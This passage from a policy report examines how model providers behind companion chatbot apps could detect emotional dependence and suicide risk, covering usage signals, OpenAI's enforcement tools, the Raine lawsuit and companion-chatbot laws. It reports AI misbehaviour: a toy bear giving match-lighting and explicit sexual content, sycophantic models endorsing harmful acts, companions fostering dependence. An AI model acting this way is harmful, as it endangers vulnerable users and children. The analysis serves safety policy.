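| Only with the operator or the user | Spending; attempts to stop; isolation; lost sleep; trouble at work |

Pet names are the weakest textual sign of emotional dependence. Phang and colleagues' classifier checks whether the AI's message contains one. If ChatGPT calls a user "sweetie", the user has probably encouraged that kind of relationship. But a companion app's operator may have instructed its character to call every user "darling", in which case the classifier would flag them all.

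Statements such as "you're the only one I can talk to" are stronger evidence, because a user is less likely to write them out of habit. But in a role-play app, they may be a character's lines. The prompts for both companies' classifiers are public, so a provider could run them on API traffic, but it would first have to find out how often the classifiers flag contented users of companion apps.

A provider can also look for evidence in the companion's messages. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described saying good morning to her companion and telling him she loved him, and he then kept asking whether she really did. Other participants also felt responsible for their companion's feelings. The provider's model writes the companion's messages, so the provider can look for questions like his without judging the user's state of mind. Such questions show that the app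 may encourage dependence, but not whether a particular user has become dependent.

A high rating from the user doesn't rule out a problem. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

The provider sees the signs in the last row of the table only by chance or if the operator chooses to share them. Dana might mention that she spent her holiday money on the app, and the provider receives that message if it is recent. An attempt to stop might show up as a four-day gap in her requests, but a holiday would look the same. If she deletes her account and opens a new one a week later, the provider can't connect the two accounts and misses what might be the clearest sign of lost control in her history.

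### Computing Dana's use from request times

Request times are useful because a provider can analyse them without reading or storing any text. Suppose Dana has five sessions on day 90 and each of her messages produces one request:

| Session, in Dana's local time | Her messages |
|---|---|
| 00:10–02:50 | 88 |
| 06:05–06:25 | 12 |
| 12:30–12:55 | 15 |
| 17:40–18:15 | 20 |
| 22:00–22:50 | 25 |
| **Total: 4 hours 50 minutes** | **160** |

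Suppose too that she has had five sessions a day for the past 30 days, and that the provider keeps request times for that long. That gives it about 4,200 requests, rising from 120 to 160 a day. The provider can calculate the following if the operator sends the same identifier each time, or a new one for every session:

| Measure | Calculation | Stable identifier | New identifier every session |
|---|---|---|---|
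| Active days | Dates with at least one request | 30 out of 30 | 1 for each of 150 apparent users |
| Messages per active day | Requests divided by active days | 4,200 ÷ 30 = 140 | 28 for the average apparent user |
| Change in use | Daily average in the last seven days compared with the first seven | From 125 to 156, up 25% | None, because no apparent user returns |
| Night-time share on day 90 | Requests from midnight to 5 a.m. divided by all requests | 88 ÷ 160 = 55% | 100% for one apparent user, 0% for four |

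If Dana's identifier keeps changing, the provider sees what looks like 150 people who each tried the app once. It can still calculate the night-time share for the whole app, but it can't tell whether a few people stay up every night or many do so occasionally.

Even with a stable identifier, the provider needs Dana's time zone to calculate her night-time share. Her requests come from the operator's server, so their network address doesn't show where she lives. If the provider assumed that she sleeps during the longest gap between her requests, it would get her time zone wrong, because that gap runs from 06:25 to 12:30, when she is on the early shift at the garden centre. Taking the middle of that gap as 3:30 a.m. would shift her day back by six hours, and the provider would mistake her late-night session for an early evening one.

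The number of requests is also an imperfect count of the messages a user sends. If Dana asks the app to rewrite one of Theo's replies, the app can send another request without a new message from her. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that sometimes messaged first, which would also add requests. If an app used the provider's model to update its memories at 3 a.m. and attached each user's identifier, all its users would appear active at that hour. The provider could exclude such requests by checking whether the newest message is a new one from the user, but then it would have to process the text after all.

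Message counts can't be compared directly between text and voice either. Phang and colleagues used estimated time instead because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. If Dana moved half of her conversations to voice calls, her message count could change sharply even if she still spent 4 hours 50 minutes with Theo.

### How well does heavy use predict harm?

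A provider could measure exactly how much Dana uses the app and still learn little about whether that use harms her. In Suh and colleagues' study, frequency of use accounted for only about a fifth of the link between people's earlier motivation and their later problematic use, while emotional purpose accounted for much more. The associations with well-being in Zhang and colleagues' study were tiny. Even ChatGPT's power users, whom OpenAI selected for extreme use, gave survey answers broadly similar to those of a random sample of voice users.

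The correlation of 0.44 between frequency and problematic use allows a rough estimate of how well a provider could detect problematic use from frequency alone. If both measures followed a bell curve and the provider flagged the 10 percent of users who used AI most often, about 29 percent of those flagged would be among the 10 percent with the most problematic use, compared with 10 percent if it flagged people at random. Flagging people by their use of AI for emotional purposes would raise the figure to about 46 percent. Both signals would still be wrong about most of the people flagged. Problems were also mild in this sample, with only seven of the 114 people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

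Other evidence does link heavy use to dependence. Frequency of use predicted problematic use even among people with similar motivation. In the four-week trial, the increase in dependence was clearest among the heaviest users, which suggests that an average across all users could hide a real effect in that group. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively at first later used it more for companionship, disclosed more and were more likely to still be using it after a year. But their measure of intensity also includes whether people would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, which request times don't show.

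Usage may be more informative for companion apps than these comparisons suggest. Emotional purpose was a good predictor among people who used AI for many things, including work. Almost everyone uses a companion app for company, emotional support or stories, so purpose would separate users less well. A provider would have to make finer distinctions, such as whether Dana goes to Theo to continue the ship story or to calm down after every difficult conversation with her sister.

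Dependence may also develop without unusually heavy use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that each supportive exchange with an AI makes people more likely to seek support from it again, and that this can happen through routine use. They draw partly on the trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. If they are right, an alarm set at 100 messages a day would miss someone who sends ten but now tells a companion every worry she once told friends.

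Usage data is therefore probably better for choosing which conversations to examine than for deciding who is dependent. Dana's 25 percent increase and her late nights would be reasons to run a classifier on her recent messages. If she had also written that Theo was the only one she could talk to, the case for dependence would be much stronger. But the provider still wouldn't know why she had stopped seeing Priya, who might have been busy with a new baby.

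## What can a provider do when it detects a user at risk?

Suppose at 1:10 a.m. on day 90, Dana tells Theo that she wants to die, and the provider's classifier flags the message. If she had written it in the provider's own chat product, the provider could show her a helpline, ask a trained employee to read the conversation and perhaps alert someone she had named. Because her message came through an API, the provider controls no part of her screen and has no contact details for her, so it can usually reach only the operator.

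| Response | In the provider's own product | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The model encourages her to seek help, and the app can add local helplines | The model can encourage her to seek help, within the operator's persona |
| Interruption | A break reminder, or an end to the conversation | A delayed or refused reply, which the operator's app has to explain |
| Alert | A parent or trusted contact whose details are on file | The operator, if the provider has a system for this |
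| Human review | Staff can read the conversation and check the account's history | Staff can read only stored requests, and need an identifier to link them reliably |
| Authorities | The police, in some cases | The police, but the provider may not know who she is |
| Loss of access | Suspension or closure of her account | A block on her identifier, or suspension of the whole app |

OpenAI has described both kinds of response in some detail, so most of the evidence below is about ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. None of it is about a companion app user in crisis.

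Of these responses, only the model's reply reaches every user, with or without an identifier. It can work well, as it usually did on Ash when the live classifier missed the danger. But the request may not show which country Dana lives in, so the model could give her the wrong helpline. The operator's instructions may also discourage Theo from stepping out of character. OpenAI advises operators that serve minors to use its current flagship models, which have its latest safety protections, but companion apps have an incentive to choose cheaper ones.

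Responses to dependence are even harder to carry over to companion apps. OpenAI can remind ChatGPT users to take a break. It also says that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens*. Many companion apps sell romantic conversation to adults, so a provider that applied the rule against romantic language to them would be banning their product.

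### The Raine complaint

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company detected his distress for months and did not act on it effectively. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes his decline as a pattern that "OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped".

Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the figures behind this allegation. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, citing court filings, reports that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted anyone.

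OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). This doesn't contradict the allegation about the flags, because ChatGPT could have recommended help that many times without anyone at OpenAI or in his family learning that he was in danger.

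If the figures are right, a reviewer who looked only at the flags with the highest confidence would have had to read 23 messages. The published excerpts don't show how many other users had as many flags, so it's hard to tell how much his account would have stood out. But OpenAI could at least have counted his flags, because they all belonged to one account. If the same messages had come through a companion app that sent no identifiers, OpenAI would have had up to 377 flags and no easy way to tell that they concerned one boy.

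Courthouse News reported that the parents also allege that OpenAI's free classifier, the Moderation API, gave a self-harm risk score of 0 percent to the last image he sent, which showed the means he was about to use. ChatGPT had months of his messages that explained the image, but a classifier that scores one item at a time would not have used them.

The lawsuit asks, among other remedies, for ChatGPT to automatically end conversations when suicide or self-harm methods come up, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). This would stop the model from supplying dangerous details, but the model could also withhold those details and keep talking to the user. OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT focused on involving another person.

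### Parents, trusted contacts and the police

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. If a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, an automated system flags possible self-harm and sends the exchange to trained staff. If the staff find signs of acute distress, they may notify the parent by email, text or push notification, unless the parent has opted out (Jackson, 2025, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). The parent cannot read the conversation.

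OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, available since May 2026. A user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but doesn't share a transcript.

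OpenAI is more reluctant to involve the police when adults are a danger only to themselves. In September 2025, it cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Later that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if a minor was suicidal, OpenAI would try to contact the parents or, in particularly severe cases, the local police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

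All of these alerts depend on information that ChatGPT's users give OpenAI directly. Suppose Dana also has a ChatGPT account and has named her sister Lena as her trusted contact. If she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, Lena may be alerted within about an hour. But if she says it to Theo, whose replies also come from an OpenAI model, OpenAI can't connect the message to her ChatGPT account, so Lena isn't alerted. The operator could offer a similar feature, since it has Dana's account with the app and could ask her for a contact, but it would also need people to review the cases.

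### OpenAI's enforcement steps in the API

OpenAI introduced a set of safety checks with GPT-5 to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. A classifier sorts requests by risk, and OpenAI lists four possible consequences:

| Step | What happens | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI holds back a streamed reply while it runs more checks, and sends nothing if the request fails them | One user, for one reply |
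| Block | Every later request with the user's safety identifier returns an error | One user, indefinitely |
| Warning | After repeated high-risk requests, the operator gets an error and an email | The operator |
| Loss of access | If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts the operator off from the model | Everyone who uses the app |

OpenAI uses the block only for violations it is highly confident about, and says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. It expects operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

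OpenAI's documentation limits restrictions on user identifiers to "risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity", though OpenAI adds that its criteria may change. Under separate rules for hacking, OpenAI reviews cases and issues warnings before it restricts a single user. An operator that considers a restriction mistaken can ask support to lift it before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI can also refuse individual requests from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), sometimes partway through a reply.

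Neither set of rules mentions suicide, self-harm or emotional dependence. OpenAI's wider usage policies apply to all API customers, so OpenAI could act against an app that encouraged self-harm. But it doesn't seem to have published any steps for when a user is in danger and the app has broken no rule.

### Could an existing alert reach the operator?

No model provider seems to document an alert to operators that a user may be at risk of self-harm. The nearest thing is OpenAI's self-harm score, which an operator can request with each reply, but it doesn't draw on anything else OpenAI may have noticed about the user. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company added this option in June, along with a dashboard where operators can see which safety identifiers had requests blocked.

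OpenAI can send operators other safety alerts through webhooks, which are automatic messages from OpenAI's servers to an address the operator has set up. OpenAI's *Webhook Events* lists four safety events: a warning issued about a safety identifier, the deactivation of a safety identifier, a safety alert for an API project, and a safety alert for an enterprise workspace.

The message itself contains little more than a reference number. The operator's server uses the number to fetch a record, whose fields appear in OpenAI's *Safety*, a page of its API reference:

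| | Alert for an API project | Warning or deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To report that an AI agent may have misbehaved | To report enforcement against an end user |
| Points to | A request and a response | An identifier |
| Categories | Unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity; "other" | Warning; deactivation |
| Explanation | A standard description of the category, or nothing | A text field, which may be empty |

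Either record could carry a self-harm alert with small changes. For example, if OpenAI added a self-harm category to its project alerts, the operator would receive one after Dana's message at 1:10. If the operator had kept the request number, it could use it to find her account, then show her a helpline for her country or ask a member of staff to read the conversation. This would work even without a safety identifier, and OpenAI would not need to learn Dana's name.

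OpenAI could file such an alert under the category "other" today, but the operator would learn almost nothing from that label. The warning record refers directly to a person, but using it would imply that Dana had broken a rule. For either record, OpenAI would also need a classifier that detects users in crisis. The current alerts come from OpenAI's misalignment monitoring, which doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, so apps that use that API would need separate monitoring.

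Alerts might also arrive too slowly. OpenAI sends a project alert only once an "approved" alert is available, and it doesn't say how long approval takes. If the operator's server is down, OpenAI keeps trying to deliver the message for up to 72 hours, which could be far too late for Dana. A warning attached to the reply itself, as the moderation scores are, would reach the app at once.

The operator also needs someone to act on the alert. In the earlier calculation, a classifier flagged about 1,130 of an app's 100,000 weekly users. If each case took ten minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 190 hours a week, or nearly five full-time jobs. A companion company with a staff of seven could not do this, especially overnight, but its software could still show a helpline automatically after every alert.

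### Why tools against misuse fit a crisis badly

OpenAI's enforcement steps make sense when the user is trying to get something dangerous. If someone asks for help making a chemical weapon, refusing keeps the information from them, and blocking them makes it harder to try again. Dana isn't trying to get anything dangerous from Theo unless she asks about methods, and the model can refuse that request without ending the conversation.

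A delayed reply would be a poor response to Dana's message. OpenAI suggests that apps show a loading spinner while the extra checks run, and if a request fails them, no text arrives. If Dana wrote that she wanted to die, she would see the spinner and then get no answer. The app could show a helpline instead, but the operator would need to know why the reply was missing. OpenAI has specific error codes for hacking and for misbehaving agents, and a similar code for self-harm would let the operator program the app to show the helpline.

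Blocking Dana would end a 90-day relationship in the middle of a crisis without putting Dana in touch with anyone. The block might also be permanent, since OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. Even a message limit distressed some of the heavily reliant users in Anthropic's study of Claude.ai. Other users who heard of such blocks might avoid mentioning suicide to their companions, which would make later crises harder to detect.

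The block might not stop the conversation. If the app's gateway treated the error as an outage and switched to another provider's model, Theo would keep replying, but the provider that recognised the danger would not receive Dana's later messages.

In the earlier example, suspending the operator would cut off all 100,000 weekly users, of whom only 150 were at risk. A rule that counted flagged requests across the whole app, as OpenAI's rule for hazardous information does, would also penalise operators for having many distressed users. An app for bereaved people could easily exceed a limit that a harmful app with fewer users stayed below.

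The usual seven days' notice is also short for a small company. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with thousands of users asked for advice after receiving such a warning. The developer thought it might take more than 14 days to find the problem, fix it and release an update. The app did not run every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, because that would have slowed it down.

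The case for suspension is stronger when the product itself endangers users. If an operator instructed its companions to discourage users from seeking help, warning the operator might achieve nothing, and cutting off the app could protect all its users.

### The FoloToy bear

The clearest public example of OpenAI cutting off a companion product is Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy. The toy used OpenAI's technology to talk to children. In late 2025, the US consumer group PIRG tested it and three other toys for a toy safety report.

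Kumma told the testers how to find and light matches, according to Michigan Public (2025). It also discussed sexual subjects at length. When the testers brought up "kink", it described the topic in detail and asked about the user's preferences, AFP reported. The testers conceded that a child probably wouldn't use that word or ask follow-up questions as an adult would, but they were surprised by how readily the bear introduced new explicit material.

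PIRG said on 14 November that OpenAI had told the group it had suspended the developer of an AI teddy bear, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services to endanger or sexualise minors. The company told Fox Business that these rules apply to every developer on its API and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*).

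The case shows that a provider can act quickly against an operator once it has evidence. But according to the published accounts, outside testers reported the bear's behaviour first, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI could have found the problem in its own traffic. OpenAI's systems may have flagged some conversations earlier, but the company has apparently not said so. The testers also had an advantage over a classifier, because they knew the product was a children's toy and could talk to it for up to an hour at a time.

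FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys from sale and began a safety audit. It later resumed selling Kumma with what it said were new safeguards and better filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. By the time of AFP's report, the bear was using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to FoloToy's website. OpenAI had stopped the toy from using its models, but with the bear on Coze, OpenAI presumably no longer received the conversations that would show whether the new safeguards worked.

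## What does the law require operators and providers to know and report?

Under the US companion-chatbot laws, Dana's message at 1:10 a.m. creates duties for the company that runs Theo's app and probably none for the company whose model generates his replies. China's rules also focus on the companion service. EU law places duties on model providers, but one user's crisis would rarely trigger them. None of the laws described here requires an operator to give the model provider information about its users.

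| Law | In force | Who must act | What they must detect or report | Does it cover a company that only supplies the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Companion-chatbot operators | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm; a yearly count of crisis referrals | Probably not |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Mainly operators that admit children | Imminent threats of suicide or self-harm by a child | Probably not |
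| New York | November 2025 | Anyone who operates or provides an AI companion | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Probably not, but the wording is looser |
| China | July 2026 | Providers of human-like interaction services | Emotional distress | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2025 | Model providers and app builders, with separate duties | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Yes |

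### California's SB 243

The enacted text of *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that the definition covers more than chatbot developers, so a company can't avoid the law by building on someone else's model.

The model provider doesn't fit the definition well, because it sells the operator access to its model, and the operator's app offers the chatbot to users. The law doesn't mention suppliers of models or servers. A plaintiff could argue that the platform works only because the provider's model answers every message, but the same argument would cover the company that rents out the servers.

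A company can be an operator for one product and only a supplier for another. CalMatters (2025) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot that SB 243 covers. If two Californians tell the same OpenAI model that they want to die, one through ChatGPT and the other through a companion app, OpenAI has duties under the law to the ChatGPT user, and the app's operator has them to the companion app user.

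An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that operators may need to monitor both prompts and replies in real time to comply. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

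When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law does not require operators to look for emotional dependence in users of any age.

### What the yearly reports will contain

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The first reports should cover 2026, so operators already need to be counting referrals. The reports must not include any identifiers or personal information about users.

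The referral count will be hard to interpret. The classifier in the earlier example flagged about 1,130 people a week. If the app showed each of them one referral a week, it would report about 59,000 referrals a year. About seven in eight of those would have gone to people who were not at risk, but readers couldn't tell that from the total. A competitor whose classifier missed most crises would report far fewer referrals and might look safer.

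The count would also miss referrals that the model makes on its own if the operator included only the notices its classifier triggered. Ash's chatbot usually made such referrals when the live classifier missed the danger.

SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. An operator could presumably cite a classifier's published test results, even if nobody had tested the classifier on conversations with companion chatbots.

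### Adam's Law and child users

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). As given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law's definition of an operator refers to making a companion chatbot available to a user, without the word "platform". This might make it slightly easier to argue that the law covers a model provider, but the provider still deals with the operator, not the user.

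SB 1119 requires operators that admit children to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. It must keep records of the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has alerted a parent or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

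According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have required an alert to a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, including severe psychological or emotional harm. That might have included harmful dependence on a companion. The final version requires alerts only for suicide and self-harm.

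The law addresses dependence through product design. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child may use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits.

If a 15-year-old used the app exactly as Dana does, for 4 hours 50 minutes a day, the session that began at 00:10 would have to end at 01:10, which is when Dana wrote that she wanted to die. The provision on time limits makes no exception for a crisis, although the operator would still have to refer the child to a crisis service. The daily limit also covers only one operator's chatbots, so the child could spend another two hours on a competing app.

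Operators must also turn off memory of earlier conversations by default, except for information needed for the child's safety. An operator could therefore drop the note about ferns and the ship story but keep one about suicidal thoughts on day 41. The exemption allows operators to keep such safety summaries but doesn't require them to.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, when most California bills signed in 2026 come into force, but most of its new protections start on 1 July 2027. For the six months in between, California law might therefore not require break reminders on companion apps.

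### New York and the other states

New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to crisis services (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues (Counsel Stack, *§ 1702*, 2026). The law doesn't require operators to report how many crises they detect.

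Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user". JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reads this as covering both operators and providers of AI companions. But the provider of a companion may not be the provider of its model. The law defines an AI companion as a system that retains information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters.

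With a stateless API, the operator's software supplies Theo's memory, and the operator's instructions probably prompt him to ask how Dana is feeling. The complete app meets the definition, but the model alone doesn't. The argument would be weaker for a provider that also stored the conversations, as OpenAI's Conversations API does, though that provider could still say it offers the companion to the operator, not to a user.

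*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to the governor and that Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

The Oregon and Washington laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They build on the disclosures and crisis service referrals in California's SB 243, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Washington defines a companion chatbot much as California does. Washington also restricts techniques that keep minors engaged, such as building romantic bonds or presenting purchases as necessary to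 maintain the relationship, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Oregon lets individuals sue for statutory damages, LexBlog reports.

Idaho's and Nebraska's laws take effect on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the Idaho law as closely modelled on Nebraska's. Each law's definition of an operator determines whether it covers a company that only supplies the model, and California alone has two different definitions.

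California regulates model developers directly under another law, SB 53, but only for catastrophic risks. National Law Review gives the threshold as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Dozens of suicides among users of different companion apps probably wouldn't count as a single incident, even if the same model contributed to all of them.

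### China's rules on human-like services

Five Chinese government agencies jointly published rules for human-like AI services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the authorities were responding to risks such as emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

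The rules cover services that simulate a person's character and way of communicating while offering emotional care, companionship or support. According to IAPP, providers of these services must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and curb addictive use. These duties go further than SB 243 and New York's law, which require operators to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm but not to lesser distress or excessive use.

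"Provider" here means the provider of the companion service, which corresponds to the operator in Dana's case. A company that sells general access to a model doesn't obviously offer such a service, but the authorities might disagree if the company knew its customer was running a companion app. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) lists Article 12 as a user identification requirement. This could help the service identify its users more reliably, but it wouldn't necessarily tell the model's supplier anything about them.

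### The EU's division between models and apps

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from the systems built with them, and it uses the word "provider" for the companies responsible for either. If Theo's app were available in the EU, its operator would be the provider of an AI system, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be the provider of the model inside it. An operator that fine-tunes a model usually remains only a system provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a modified model only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

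The Act requires model providers to give operators, the companies that build on their models, documentation about what the models can and cannot do. The required information is about the model, not the people who use it. Operators must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, a duty that IAPP reported would begin on 2 August 2026.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to a person's health. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with these rules, states that harm to health can be mental or physical. Companies that sign it have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic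 and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

This is the clearest duty these laws place on a model provider, but it would seldom apply in a case like Dana's. If she were admitted to hospital after months of conversations in which Theo had deepened her despair, that might count as a serious incident. But her family might complain to the operator without knowing whose model the app used, and the model provider's 15 days wouldn't start until it learned of the model's role.

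The code also asks signatories to keep monitoring their models for systemic risks after release, for example by collecting feedback from end users. Every signatory must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A provider could monitor all four thoroughly without looking for signs of emotional dependence.

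The code asks signatories to make it easier for users, and for companies that build on their models, to report serious incidents to them. Of the measures described here, this comes closest to having operators tell providers about someone in trouble. But the code doesn't require operators to report anything, and a serious incident can be reported only after someone has been harmed.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

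In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies monitored harm to users, particularly children, before and after release, how they made money from engagement, and how they used or shared personal information from conversations.

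All seven offered chatbots to consumers. Snap's answers could be especially useful for understanding apps like Theo's, because its chatbot, My AI, launched on an OpenAI model. They might show what Snap told OpenAI about its users and which of the two companies looked for signs of distress. The FTC doesn't appear to have published its findings or taken enforcement action based on them.

A separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public in the autumn of 2026. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the investigation concerns the risks that increasingly autonomous AI systems could pose to consumers. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

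### Where the required information goes

The US laws give operators new reasons to learn about their users, but the results go to parties other than the model provider. SB 243 requires operators to send California's suicide-prevention office a yearly count with no user identifiers. Under Adam's Law, parents may receive alerts and auditors check the operator's compliance.

Adam's Law could even make it harder to tell the model provider more. It restricts operators from using or sharing a child's personal information beyond what certain purposes require, such as providing a service the child has requested. Sending a child's messages to the model is presumably necessary to produce a reply. It's less clear whether an operator could also send her age or a record of past crises so that the provider could monitor her safety. (Data-protection law and the new laws on age signals affect this too.)

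Adam's Law creates one channel that a model provider could use to alert an operator. Operators that admit children must offer a public way for third parties to report an incident involving a risk to a child. If OpenAI noticed that a child on another company's app was in danger, it could presumably file a report that included the request number, which might allow the operator to find the account. The law does not require the provider to do so.

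### Who should bear the duty?

The best reason to leave the duties in Adam's Law with the operator is that they depend on things only the operator has. Alerting a parent requires a linked account, and enforcing a one-hour limit requires control of the session. If the law put the same duties on the model provider, the provider would need to identify the child and track her across requests, and a second company would then hold a copy of her most private disclosures.

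The operator also shapes the companion's behaviour. Liao and colleagues' tests of Character.AI showed how much the persona can matter even when the model stays the same. If only the model's supplier were held responsible, operators would have little reason to fix a dangerous persona.

The best argument for sharing the duty starts with how the model was trained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that chatbots become sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree with users) when developers adjust them using human feedback. It cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. It also cites a letter to several major AI developers in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns" that undermine people's autonomy.

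An operator can tell Theo not to flatter Dana, but it can't retrain a model it reaches through an API. The provider can retrain the model, which would benefit every app built on it. Yet Adam's Law makes the operator responsible for preventing excessive flattery. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, objected that an earlier version of the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Testing another company's model for every behaviour on the law's list would be a heavy burden for a companion company with seven employees.

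These arguments support dividing the duties by what each company controls. The provider should be responsible for tendencies that its training gives the model, such as sycophancy, and the operator for its personas, age checks, time limits and contact with parents. Both could reasonably have a duty to detect crises, because Dana's newest message passes through both companies' systems. A law could require the provider to return a self-harm score with every reply, as OpenAI already does for operators that ask, and require the operator to act on it. The provider would need no more information about Dana than it receives now.

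The operator and provider would find it harder to share the work of detecting dependence, because the provider would need a stable identifier to follow Dana's use over time. None of these laws requires the operator to send one.

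## What is the least information operators could be required to pass on?

A model provider could require operators to send extra information as a condition of using its model. Dana's operator would then send more than the text of her conversation with Theo. Each extra field might help the provider notice that she is in trouble, but it would also give a second company another fact about her. A sensible requirement would therefore include only the fields that make a real difference to her safety.

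A field belongs in the requirement if it meets four conditions:

- It restores a signal that the text of the request lacks.
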